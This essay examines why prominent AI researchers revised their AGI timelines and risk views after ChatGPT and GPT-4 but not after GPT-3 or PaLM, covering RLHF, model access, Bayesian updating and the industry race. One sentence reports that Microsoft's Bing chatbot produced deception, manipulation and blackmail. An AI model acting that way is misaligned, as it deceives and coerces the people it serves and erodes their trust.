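# Why AI researchers changed their views after ChatGPT and not after GPT-3

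## GPT-3, PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the question they raise

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The AI company OpenAI described one such model, GPT-3, in a paper in May 2020. It released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on a descendant of GPT-3, on 30 November 2022, and announced a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That spring, some of the most famous AI researchers said publicly that they had changed their minds. They now thought AI as capable as people might be years away rather than generations, and might be very dangerous. They had made no such announcements when GPT-3 made headlines in 2020 or when Google announced PaLM, a still larger model, in April 2022.

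The later models were better, which may explain the change in views, but it is hard to judge how much better they were without knowing what each model was and how much work it took to get useful results from it.

### Continuing text and following instructions

GPT-3 was a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

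Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model to each new job by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples of that job. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and left the model's parameters unchanged. To get a translation, they would type a series of English phrases, each followed by its French equivalent, and then one more English phrase. The most likely continuation is that phrase in French. This method is called few-shot prompting, and the team typically used between ten and a hundred examples. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

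They reported that, with prompts like these, GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic. It could also write news articles that human judges had difficulty telling from articles by people. It struggled with some tests of reading and of whether one sentence follows from another. They also found that models did better with examples than with a bare instruction, by a margin that often widened as the models grew. So someone who typed a plain request into the largest GPT-3 and judged it by the result was probably seeing it well below its best. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability it has, and with a base model this took some skill.

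OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows what happened without that skill. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, since a web page with one such sentence may well be a list of them. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend, gave a similar explanation in Axios's *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random web page. OpenAI then gave the same request to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, which it announced in January 2022. The answer began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they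 saw", and explained that they sent the pictures back so everyone could look.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of this further training. First, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called instruction tuning, trains a base model to do what a request asks instead of merely continuing the text. Second, the contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a separate program, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Third, the team used the reward model to score the tuned GPT-3's outputs, and adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that scored higher. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human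 feedback, or RLHF.

Instruction tuning and RLHF both push a model towards better answers, but in different ways. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that instruction tuning corrects the model piece by piece towards one particular answer, while RLHF scores whole answers against each other and so also teaches the model what to avoid. One weakness of RLHF is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, for InstructGPT, this judgement came mostly from their own contractors and researchers.

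An important question is whether this training gave the model new abilities or only made it better at using those it had. OpenAI leaned towards the second view. It wrote that one way to think of the process was that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. Its reason was that the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. An example in Lambert's book supports this view. Lambert gave the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to two much later models of the same size. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, supplied George W. Bush and then rambled on about Jeb Bush, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, and stopped. Both models knew the answer, but a president's name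 is an easy case and offers little evidence about harder skills such as reasoning through a problem. Tuning also did not cure GPT-3's faults. InstructGPT still made things up and often failed to notice when a question rested on a false premise.

### PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Google, meanwhile, was making base models bigger. On 4 April 2022, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced a model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Few-shot prompting was still the main way to use it. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include the intermediate steps of a solution, Google's team reported large gains on multi-step arithmetic and common-sense problems. PaLM could also write computer code, translate it between programming languages, and explain jokes that appeared nowhere on the web. These results were public nearly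 eight months before ChatGPT was released.

ChatGPT was a smaller technical step than its fame suggests. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by nearly the same methods but with added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. It was built on a GPT-3.5 model whose original training had ended in early 2022. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists who built ChatGPT, said the team had not wanted "to oversell it as a big fundamental advance" (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). OpenAI advertised its ability to answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse improper requests. When OpenAI asked both models about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT answered that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT first pointed out that he died in 1506 and then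 played along. ChatGPT was also free to use, which was new. OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense.

GPT-4 was a bigger step. It accepted images as well as text, and *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) placed it in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. The report also acknowledged that GPT-4 still invented facts, made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience. OpenAI kept the model's size, training data and training method secret, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could not tell what had produced the improvement. OpenAI's staff had accurately predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth of the computing power or less. Brown and colleagues had already pointed in 2020 to evidence that prediction errors fall smoothly as models grow. Researchers who took that trend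 seriously at the time had grounds to expect much better models, but not to know which abilities those models would have or when.

### The reception of GPT-3 in 2020

Hundreds of media outlets wrote about GPT-3 within about three months of its paper, as Marcus and Davis (2020) noted in their sceptical assessment, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Robert Dale, who followed the language-technology industry, called it the most significant AI news event of the year by column inches. His *GPT-3* (Dale, 2020) collected the headlines. The New York Times wrote on 29 July that machines were getting "terrifyingly good" at writing, and in late August The Telegraph told its readers to be very worried about AI-generated text. Dale observed that the articles were mostly calmer than their headlines.

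People commonly reacted to GPT-3 with awe, then listed its defects. MIT Technology Review headlined its July article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. The game programmer John Carmack felt "a slight shiver" on finding that GPT-3 could sort of write code. Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, complained that the hype was "way too much".

Sceptics had good reason to discount the samples of GPT-3's writing in circulation. As Dale explained, many were the best of several attempts at the same prompt, and people had thrown the gibberish away. The Guardian printed an essay under GPT-3's name that its editors had assembled from the best parts of eight essays it had written. Most readers had no access to the model, so they could not check the samples themselves. Dale concluded that GPT-3 suited fiction and drafting, with a person looking over the result, but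 not any job where the truth of the answer mattered.

People also argued about larger questions. Annette Zimmermann, who edited *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of responses by nine philosophers, wrote in it that some in the technology world hoped and feared that the model was a step towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a still hypothetical AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. Among specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, the argument turned bitter. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 of them about those years. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, recalled setting GPT-3 logic questions to show colleagues that it was a party trick, then having to admit to them that it was "much more than a party trick". The linguist Emily Bender wrote a paper with Timnit Gebru, then at Google, on the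 harms of building ever larger models, and the field divided over it.

Some researchers changed their minds in 2020, and some began to voice their worries publicly. The question is why others, including several of the most eminent, changed their views only after ChatGPT.

### What changed in 2023, and three ways to explain it

Geoffrey Hinton was one of the most respected scientists in AI for his work on neural networks, the kind of program that underlies all these models. In May 2023 he left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he told The New York Times he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, described a similar change of view that August. Machine learning researchers more broadly also came to expect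 AGI sooner. According to Lovely, the median respondent to a 2023 survey gave it a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar earlier survey.

The "views" that changed were of several kinds, and Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes three. The first was Bengio's timeline. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as the year by which someone thinks it 50% likely. Bengio had expected human-level AI in decades to centuries, and now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Bengio also came to think AI was more dangerous, and that misuse or loss of control over AI systems could lead to catastrophe. Finally, Bengio publicly signed an open letter that urged caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

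For Bengio, all of this happened within a few months, but it can take longer. He had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and had followed its argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He went on working as before, largely because such systems seemed so far off, and took the argument more seriously once he expected them sooner. Hinton said that he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, so his departure in May 2023 dates his freedom to speak but is a poor guide to when his beliefs changed. Researchers could also mean different things by "danger". Many thought GPT-3 was dangerous in 2020 because it produced falsehoods and bigotry, and a researcher could have agreed with them while finding talk of AI escaping human control absurd, both then and in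 2023.

At least three explanations could account for the timing, and more than one may be true of the same person. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have been able to do things that earlier models could not, so researchers who saw them reasonably changed their views. Or GPT-3 and its successors may already have had most of these abilities, and a free chat window let researchers see for themselves what had previously taken access and careful prompting to bring out. Or researchers' beliefs may have changed less than what they said, because ChatGPT drew public attention to AI and made it easier for those who had kept their worries to themselves to voice them.

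## The view that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new evidence

The simplest explanation for the timing is that researchers learned things in 2023 that they could not have known in 2020. If so, it was reasonable for them to change their opinions in response to the new evidence. Bengio is the best test case because he published his opinions both before and after he changed them.

### Bengio's account

Bengio had a professional reason to expect ChatGPT to fail, because he had worked for years on giving neural networks what he calls "system 2" abilities. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used that name for slow, deliberate thinking, and "system 1" for fast, associative thinking. Bengio recalls that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found cases where its output was incoherent and took them as a sign that it was still a long way from deliberate reasoning. In Eye on AI's *Yoshua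 Bengio Weighs in on the Pause and Building a World Model*, an interview from spring 2023, he described asking ChatGPT to add or multiply numbers. It did well with single-digit numbers but usually failed with three-digit ones, even when he told it to work step by step.

He nevertheless changed his mind within a month or two of the release. ChatGPT still made mistakes, but he was increasingly impressed by how well it did otherwise. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were in effect passing the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether people in a text chat can tell a machine from a human. He had not expected this, and he says many others had not either. After GPT-4 came out, he saw progress on deliberate reasoning too, and he cut his timeline from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years.

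On The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, Bengio said that most AI researchers had expected something like the level of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI in perhaps 50. If that whole timeline had moved up by 10 to 20 years, human-level AI would still have been 30 to 40 years away. Bengio shortened his own estimate by much more than that, so he must also have changed his mind about how much work remained.

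Bengio explained that he had seen two large gaps between AI and people, one in language and one in reasoning. ChatGPT had mostly closed the language gap, and he had worked for more than two years on a new way of training networks that might close the reasoning gap. He told a US Senate subcommittee that July that this work led him to think researchers could be close to a breakthrough (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). His new estimate therefore rested partly on what he had seen ChatGPT do and partly on his opinion of his own research, and outsiders had less reason to share that opinion.

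People often misremember how they changed their minds, but what Bengio published at the time mostly fits his account. In *Hopes for 2023*, a collection of New Year wishes published in the newsletter The Batch at the end of December 2022, he wrote that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" between the best systems and people. (Scaling up means building the same kind of model with more parameters, data and computing power.) He may have drafted this before he had used ChatGPT much, but he still held a version of this view in early 2023, when he and his student Edward Hu wrote the post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They granted that scaling "seems to work really well" but thought it unlikely to fix the models' factual errors and unpredictable behaviour. They pointed to a contest that had found many tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones.

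Bengio never came to believe that scaling alone would be enough. In his Senate testimony he still thought some aspects of reasoning were missing, and contrasted this with Hinton's belief that the necessary ingredients were probably already known.

### Why the second jump can count for more

The most general argument for the evidence view applies regardless of research programme. GPT-3 was a surprising jump in ability, but a single jump may be a fluke, and many methods improve quickly for a while and then stall. When GPT-4 brought another jump, apparently from much the same method, the progress began to look like a trend.

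A made-up example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a researcher in early 2020 thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling will keep working until it produces human-level AI and an 80% chance that it will stall first. A jump like GPT-3 has an 80% chance of happening if scaling will keep working, and a 40% chance if it will stall later. GPT-3 is then twice as likely in the first case, so its appearance moves the odds from 20:80 to 40:80, and the researcher's 20% rises to 33%.

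Now suppose that a second jump, as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, again has an 80% chance if scaling will continue. If scaling will stall, the chance is only 20%, since the slowdown should be starting to show by then. The jump is four times as likely if scaling will continue, so the odds that it will continue rise from 40:80 to 160:80, or from 33% to 67%. The researcher reasoned correctly both times, but GPT-3 raised their estimate by 13 percentage points and GPT-4 raised it by 33. Even if GPT-4 had been no stronger as evidence than GPT-3, it would have raised the estimate from 33% to 50%, a rise of 17 points.

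The effect on a timeline is more dramatic. Suppose that if scaling carries on, human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, and that if scaling stalls, it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 100 years from now. Ignoring the few years that passed between the models, the researcher's forecasts look like this:

| | Chance that scaling reaches human level | Time until human-level AI is 50% likely |
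|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-3 | 20% | 50 years |
| After GPT-3 | 33% | 40 years |
| After GPT-4 | 67% | 15 years |

GPT-3 takes 10 years off the researcher's forecast and GPT-4 takes off 25, because GPT-4 convinces the researcher that scaling will probably work. Someone who heard only the forecasts would think the researcher had dismissed GPT-3 and then overreacted to GPT-4.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses when people can reasonably expect their own views to change. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk for more than five years, noticed that people became more worried each time a better model came out, and asked whether they should have expected this. He argues that a person should give at most a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Within these limits, people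 can reasonably expect to become more worried, if some less likely turn of events would leave them much less worried.

The imaginary researcher passes this test. After GPT-3, they thought a second jump was 40% likely (a third of 80% plus two thirds of 20%). If no jump had come, their estimate would have dropped from 33% to 11%. Before GPT-4, then, their estimate was more likely to fall than to double, so GPT-4 was news to them. A researcher who had been 90% sure that something like GPT-4 was coming could not explain a large change of view this way, because an event they thought 90% likely can raise a 33% belief to at most 37%. The argument from a second data point therefore works only for people whom GPT-4 surprised, and Bengio has said he was one of them.

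### The unchanged design, the scaling papers and PaLM

Bengio was surprised by how much ability came from applying the method behind these systems on a large scale, but he grants the objection that GPT-4 contained no new idea. He thinks it likely that nothing fundamental had changed in the design apart from more computing power and more or better training data, and he told the Senate that the method was not revolutionary.

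The objection is weaker than it looks, because the argument from a second jump depends on the recipe staying the same. If GPT-4 had required a new invention, the next jump might have required another, and nobody can schedule an invention the way a company can schedule buying more chips. It is less certain that the recipe did stay the same, since OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training secret and Bengio, like everyone else outside the company, had to infer it.

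It is harder to explain why this was not obvious earlier, since researchers had published scaling laws by 2020. These are formulas for how a model's errors in predicting text fall as its parameters, training data and computing power increase. One answer is that the laws are narrow in scope. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) points out that they relate a model's size and the amount of a fixed kind of training text to its errors on more text of that kind. Researchers could not use them to work out how low the errors had to fall before a model could pass for a person in conversation.

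The scaling laws were also compatible with long timelines to AGI. A reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument that circulated between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. Nobody could pay that, so the growth would have to stop, and the field would go into a slump unless AGI came first. According to the same reader, the true doubling time was roughly 6 to 10 months, and the early scaling laws had underestimated how much models gained from each unit of computing power, so the growth could continue for longer. This evidence in favour of scaling was not available in 2020.

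Some people saw a trend before ChatGPT. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, was surprised that GPT-3 had not run into diminishing returns, and took this as a sign that the gains would continue. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had shown its predecessor, GPT-2, failing. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. Alexander also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version four and a half out of six. He concluded that a bigger model would probably get right whatever the current one got wrong, within a year or two.

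In a reply quoted in Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. This was a reasonable position, and Alexander himself said that his own test did not show that Marcus was wrong about whether such models could ever reach human intelligence.

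Most specialists in natural language processing sided with Marcus on this point, even after PaLM. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 of them in May and June 2022, a month or two after Google announced the model, and published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Each respondent had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the widest gap between guess and answer in the survey. The sample was only about 5% of the eligible researchers and leaned towards Americans and Twitter users, but it would have to be very unrepresentative to hide a majority for scaling. Still,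 57% of respondents agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI.

Google's PaLM results are the hardest to reconcile with the evidence view. Eleven months before GPT-4, Google reported that PaLM, a bigger model of a familiar kind, had made large gains on multi-step problems. In the worked example, a researcher who took this report at face value should have gone from 33% to 67% in April 2022, and would then have learned little from GPT-4. Yet the survey shows few signs of such a change, and Bengio still wrote in December that scaling would not fill the gap.

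Researchers had some reason to discount PaLM. Google had not released it, so they had only the company's test scores and chosen examples, and after GPT-3 they distrusted chosen examples. Such reports were weaker evidence than a conversation with the model, but they were still evidence of multi-step reasoning, the ability Bengio thought was missing. On the evidence view, PaLM should have changed researchers' minds at least partly. If it changed few minds, then much of the shift in 2023 came from the chance to use the models rather than from anything new in them.

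### The race between companies

The danger from AI models depends both on what they can do and on how carefully people develop and release them. A researcher who had predicted to the month when a model as capable as GPT-4 would arrive could still have learned a lot in 2023 about how careful people were.

In another made-up example, a researcher puts the chance of very powerful AI within 20 years at 50%, and the chance that companies would handle it disastrously at 10%, so the chance of disaster is 5%. Then the companies behave worse than expected, and the researcher raises the 10% to 30%. The chance of disaster triples to 15%, although the researcher's opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

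Before ChatGPT, the companies had given some grounds for the lower figure. Google had kept PaLM private, and OpenAI had at first limited GPT-3 to users it approved. Even Gwern, who took GPT-3 as a sign that scaling would continue, did not expect it to start an arms race, as ChatGPT later did. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an AI Arms Race*, repeats a press report that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, and that it had more than 30 million users two months later. Carlsmith notes that within weeks Google declared a "Code Red" and the head of Microsoft announced that "the race starts today". Microsoft's Bing chatbot, opened to users in February 2023, produced what Carlsmith describes as deception, manipulation and blackmail.

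Bengio drew the same lesson in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he explained why he had signed the open letter that spring. He wrote that commercial competition had increased tenfold since ChatGPT. He argued that less cautious companies now had an advantage, and he feared that the others would abandon the openness of the previous decade to keep up.

What people built with the models was also evidence. A common reason not to worry had been that chatbots only answer questions and don't pursue goals. Then programmers released Auto-GPT, software that takes a goal from a user, has the model break it into smaller goals, and connects the model to the internet to pursue them. Bengio cited Auto-GPT in his August essay and on the radio. Within only a few months, people had turned a question-answering system into one that acted, at little expense and without asking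 anyone's permission.

The case from the race holds up even if ChatGPT could do nothing that GPT-3 could not, which is an advantage over the case from capability. ChatGPT's popularity caused the race, so nobody could have observed it earlier. But the race explains only some of what changed, because it bears mainly on danger and much less on timelines, except that richer companies may build powerful AI sooner. It also wasn't news to everyone. Carlsmith notes that people who worried about AI had warned of races for years, and Bengio said in his Eye on AI interview that he had thought for many years that society was badly organised to cope with very powerful technologies.

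Researchers could also accept the evidence on timelines without sharing the alarm. Bengio told the Senate that he and his fellow 2018 Turing Award winners, Hinton and Yann LeCun, had all shortened their estimates. But Fortune (2026) reports that LeCun does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks.

### An argument that Bengio already understood

One detail in Bengio's account fits the evidence view badly. By 2019 he already knew Stuart Russell's argument about losing control of superhuman AI. He says that he understood it intellectually but had not "fully digested" what it meant for him and his career. ChatGPT did not make Russell's reasoning any more valid, yet it took ChatGPT to make Bengio act on it.

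Supporters of the evidence view can reply that new evidence about timing can reasonably change what a person does about an argument they already accept. Russell argues that if people build machines more capable than themselves and fail to give them the right goals, they may lose control of them. In 2019 Bengio thought such machines were far off and would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for them. He also thought society would gain large benefits long before the danger arrived. Once he expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, possibly from something like GPT-4, he could no longer rely on these assumptions.

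Bengio has become more critical of his earlier thinking. On the radio in 2023, he said that it is psychologically more comfortable for researchers to think that their work is good for humanity than that it could be destructive. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved. When ChatGPT came out, he wrote, "the cognitive dissonance became too much". If this is right, he had underrated the danger before 2022 given the evidence he already had, and he should have made part of his 2023 change earlier.

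Carlsmith's case separates the two ingredients more cleanly, since he had expected language models to improve fast. He writes that his explicit beliefs "weren't, and should not have been, very surprised" by the new models. Yet when he first played with one of them, some part of him reacted as if to a fire alarm. He suspects that this reaction revealed a mistake in his earlier thinking, and he had already caught himself in a similar one. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of powerful AI systems that could act on their own by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that, if such systems arrived, he would think the chance of catastrophe was only about 8%. Without needing a new model, he imagined being in that situation, realised that he would be much more frightened, and decided that 5% was too low.

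Others had the same experience to a lesser degree. One person replying to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT* wrote that their forecast had barely moved, because they had seen other language models, but that short timelines had begun to "feel a lot more real".

For people like these, ChatGPT was mostly a reminder. For Bengio it was also new evidence, because it showed a level of ability he had not expected for another 10 or 20 years, and a forecast that far off should change. The evidence view explains his shorter timeline well, but it only partly explains his new fear of losing control of AI. He had known the argument for that fear for at least three years and had, as he puts it, been "somehow looking the other way".

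## The view that ChatGPT let researchers see what GPT-3 could already do

Researchers outside Google could read about PaLM but could not use it, whereas anyone could ask ChatGPT questions on a web page. Perhaps language models had been impressive for some time, and most researchers noticed only once they could easily try one.

### Who could use the models

OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 from June 2020 through an API, which allowed a programmer's software to send text to the model and get its continuation back. At first, outsiders had to apply for access. Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API* describes a form that asked for their background and reasons, and a waiting list of tens of thousands of people, whom OpenAI admitted in batches. Those it approved could also use the Playground, a web page where they could type prompts without writing code. Marcus and Davis wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator*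 that OpenAI planned to start charging companies for access later in 2020.

Access to GPT-3 soon became easier to get. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were building on GPT-3 and more than 300 applications used it. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, so developers in the countries it served could sign up and start immediately.

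The waiting list cannot explain why researchers were slow to react in 2022, because for a year before ChatGPT many of them needed only an account to use GPT-3. The remaining obstacles were smaller. OpenAI charged for use, though a professional researcher could surely have afforded a few hundred prompts. When OpenAI began selling ChatGPT's model to programmers in 2023, the programmer Willison noted that it cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, until then the most powerful GPT-3 model. The interface suited programmers, and users had to know how to write a prompt. ChatGPT removed all these obstacles at once.

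In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman said that the model behind ChatGPT had been in OpenAI's API for about ten months. He had expected someone else to build a chatbot on it, and OpenAI had kept encouraging people to do so, but they "wouldn't quite do it". A reader of the transcript objected that OpenAI had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots. Another commented that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without causing a stir.

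The chatbots people could easily try in 2022 were often poor. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative,'*, recalls that Meta's BlenderBot 3, released that summer, could be incoherent, offensive and prone to conspiracy theories. In the autumn Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, and took the demo down after three days. Google held back partly because it had more reputation to lose. So a researcher who judged the state of the art by the free chatbots would have underrated it.

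### Why reading about a model differs from using it

Most readers had to judge GPT-3 by showcase examples. *Generation Text*, a report on its first testers, lists some of them. An entrepreneur got working code by describing what a website should do, and a student asked a series of physics questions meant to test reasoning and got many correct answers. Readers could be impressed by these examples and still reasonably wonder how many attempts the code had taken, or whether GPT-3 would still have answered the physics questions correctly if they had been reworded.

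People who had access to GPT-3 could underestimate it. Several good answers to a hard question show that a model can do that kind of task, but a bad answer can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out, and a beginner can't tell which.

Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that a model can hold a sensible conversation. Suppose also that, if the model can, a beginner's prompt will show this only one time in four. If the researcher tries once and gets nonsense, the estimate should fall only to 43%, because nonsense was likely either way. But a researcher who wrongly assumes that any reasonable prompt would work nine times in ten will drop to 9%. When a version of the same model that is easier to use then converses well, this researcher has to go from 9% to near certainty, although the model's underlying ability may not have changed.

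Using a model also lets sceptics choose the questions. Bengio began by looking for ChatGPT's failures, and Schulman, who helped make it, observed that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. A researcher with a favourite objection to language models could test it in a minute and then try a harder version. Other people's results became more informative too, because readers who doubted a ChatGPT screenshot in December 2022 could try the same prompt themselves.

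### Matthew Barnett's change of mind

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, is the clearest case of a researcher who changed his mind by using ChatGPT. He had bet against people who expected powerful AI soon. In 2023 he conceded the bet early, saying he had begun to expect powerful AI sooner a few months before, partly because of ChatGPT. Someone then asked him online whether ChatGPT was an advance on GPT-3 or only a tool for discovering what good prompt writers could already get from GPT-3. The questioner believed it was only a tool for discovery and was confused that so many people were impressed.

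Barnett replied that ChatGPT had shown him that GPT-3 "was stronger than I had thought". He had previously tried to get dialogue like ChatGPT's from GPT-3, but its replies were often incoherent, and many of the rest were superficial boilerplate, almost like BlenderBot's. After using ChatGPT and seeing other people's results on Twitter, he decided that the model's basic abilities were near the top of the range he had thought possible. He had underestimated what the right prompt, or fine-tuning, could do. He called this "a stronger update than almost anything else" he had seen from a language model.

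He said he had tried the original GPT-3 and two tuned successors, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the last of which came out days before ChatGPT. He added that he had never become an expert at prompting, since "otherwise I would have made the update sooner". If he was right, people skilled at prompting could have found the evidence in 2022.

Barnett likewise wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that his change of mind reflected his own "prior state of ignorance" rather than major new capabilities in GPT-3.5. However, he gave several other reasons for the change. He had built a forecasting model whose median date for transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) was 2037, much earlier than his intuition had suggested. He had thought more about how AI might speed up AI research. He had decided that he had underestimated the returns to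 scaling and how quickly companies might raise their training budgets to $10–100 billion. He had also seen almost everyone else shorten their timelines. It is hard to say how much ChatGPT would have changed his forecast without these other reasons.

Other people in the discussion with Barnett disagreed about whether ChatGPT was any better than earlier models. One said that text-davinci-002 had given nonsense answers to about half of their questions about cause and effect, while ChatGPT handled such questions well. In one example, a slow, unfit policeman chasing a fast thief slips on spilled oil. Text-davinci-002 said the thief would not have got away without the oil, although the policeman was never going to catch him. In another, Pete and Steve both throw rocks at a window, and the model said the window would not have shattered if Steve alone had thrown his.

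The person who had first questioned Barnett then ran both examples on several models. Text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to programmers all got the policeman question wrong and the window question right. Adding the words "Let us think" to the window question made text-davinci-002 get it wrong and a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, get it right. So text-davinci-002 could solve the window problem, but a user who added those three words would not have seen this. The policeman question is better evidence that ChatGPT had improved, since neither older model solved it with or without the added words. But with two questions and two attempts per model, the test mostly shows how easily a casual user could conclude either that ChatGPT had improved or that it had not.

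ChatGPT did not change a third participant's timeline, which had a median somewhere between 2032 and 2042. But this person had expected tuned models to lose much of their understanding of the world, and ChatGPT had not. They now worried that such a model, with more tuning and a longer memory, might approach human level without any better method, before anyone had made it safe.

### What the makers and their rivals thought

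If ChatGPT mainly revealed abilities that already existed, people who already knew about them should have found it unremarkable. In March 2023, several of its makers described it to Heaven in similar terms. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said its raw abilities on standard tests were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but it was more accessible and usable. Leike called it "not a fundamentally more capable model" and said the team did not understand why it had spread so fast. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, suggested that people who work on these models all the time forget how surprising they can be to outsiders.

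OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted, some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. Schulman told Manke in an interview for UC Berkeley that nobody at OpenAI had been that excited about ChatGPT, because GPT-4 had already finished training and was much smarter. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easier to use than models of similar quality, though it also made up slightly fewer facts. Users also showed one another how to get good results from it.

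Schulman's account gives some evidence against the view that use alone changed minds. OpenAI let 30 or 40 friends and family members try the chatbot before the release, and they liked it, but "no one really raved about it". If using a chat window were enough to astonish people, some of them should have been astonished. Perhaps friends and family of OpenAI's staff were already used to similar systems. Or perhaps people were astonished only once thousands of users were trying odd requests and sharing the best ones, as Barnett found on Twitter.

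ChatGPT's makers also had a reason to describe it as a small step, since it would have been awkward to defend their release preparations while calling the model a leap. Agarwal said that they had not considered ChatGPT a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already available, and the team prepared for the release much as it had for earlier ones.

ChatGPT's makers were comparing it with the tuned models that OpenAI had offered since early 2022, not with the GPT-3 of 2020. Their testimony therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT revealed what GPT-3.5 could do, but it is little evidence of whether researchers should have been equally impressed two years earlier.

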